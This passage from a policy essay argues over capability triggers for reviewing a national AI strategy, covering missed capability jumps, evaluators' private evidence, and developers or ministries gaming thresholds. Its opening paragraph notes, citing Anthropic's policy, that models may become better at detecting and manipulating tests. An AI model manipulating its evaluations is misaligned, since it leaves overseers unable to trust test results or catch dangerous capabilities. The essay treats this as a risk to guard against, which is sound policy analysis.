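Critics of capability triggers object that tests miss sudden jumps, and events in 2026 give them some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic also says in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

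A government can reduce this risk by accepting several kinds of evidence, including incidents. For example, companies' own reports were enough to show, without a benchmark, that AI agents could break into their systems. A trigger based on reported incidents comes too late to prevent the first one but in time to change the policy. Ministers should also keep a review date in case every test misses the change.

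The objection about private evidence is stronger. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic but still could not publish most of the evidence that had persuaded it, because Anthropic removed details that might help competitors. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress ask for the full report and subpoena it if necessary.

To trigger a strategy review, though, a minister needs only the evaluator's conclusion. METR could freely share its highest-level findings on risk, and a sentence such as "progress has roughly doubled" is enough to start a review of a skills policy. The public would have to trust the evaluator, so it matters who pays it and who chooses it. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, and the law it proposes would assign evaluators to companies so that companies can't choose lenient ones. A government institute with a legal right to see the evidence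 would be better, since a company could not threaten to withdraw its access.

Developers can also game thresholds by training just below a compute limit or rewording their own policies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted in August that if a seemingly harmless model crossed a company's threshold, the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge fits that prediction, but its November declaration does not, because the company could have waited for an observed doubling. The declaration appeared in a securities filing, and the legal penalties for misleading investors may have encouraged candour more than the safety policy did.

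Companies would have less reason to game a trigger in a national strategy, because crossing it would create work for a ministry and place no direct burden on the developer. The ministry is more likely to game it. Officials who would rather not reopen a strategy could choose a capability that no model will reach for years, or quietly avoid checking whether a model has reached it. That is a good reason to have the institute, not the minister, decide when the list's conditions are met, and to require it to publish its decision even when they are not.
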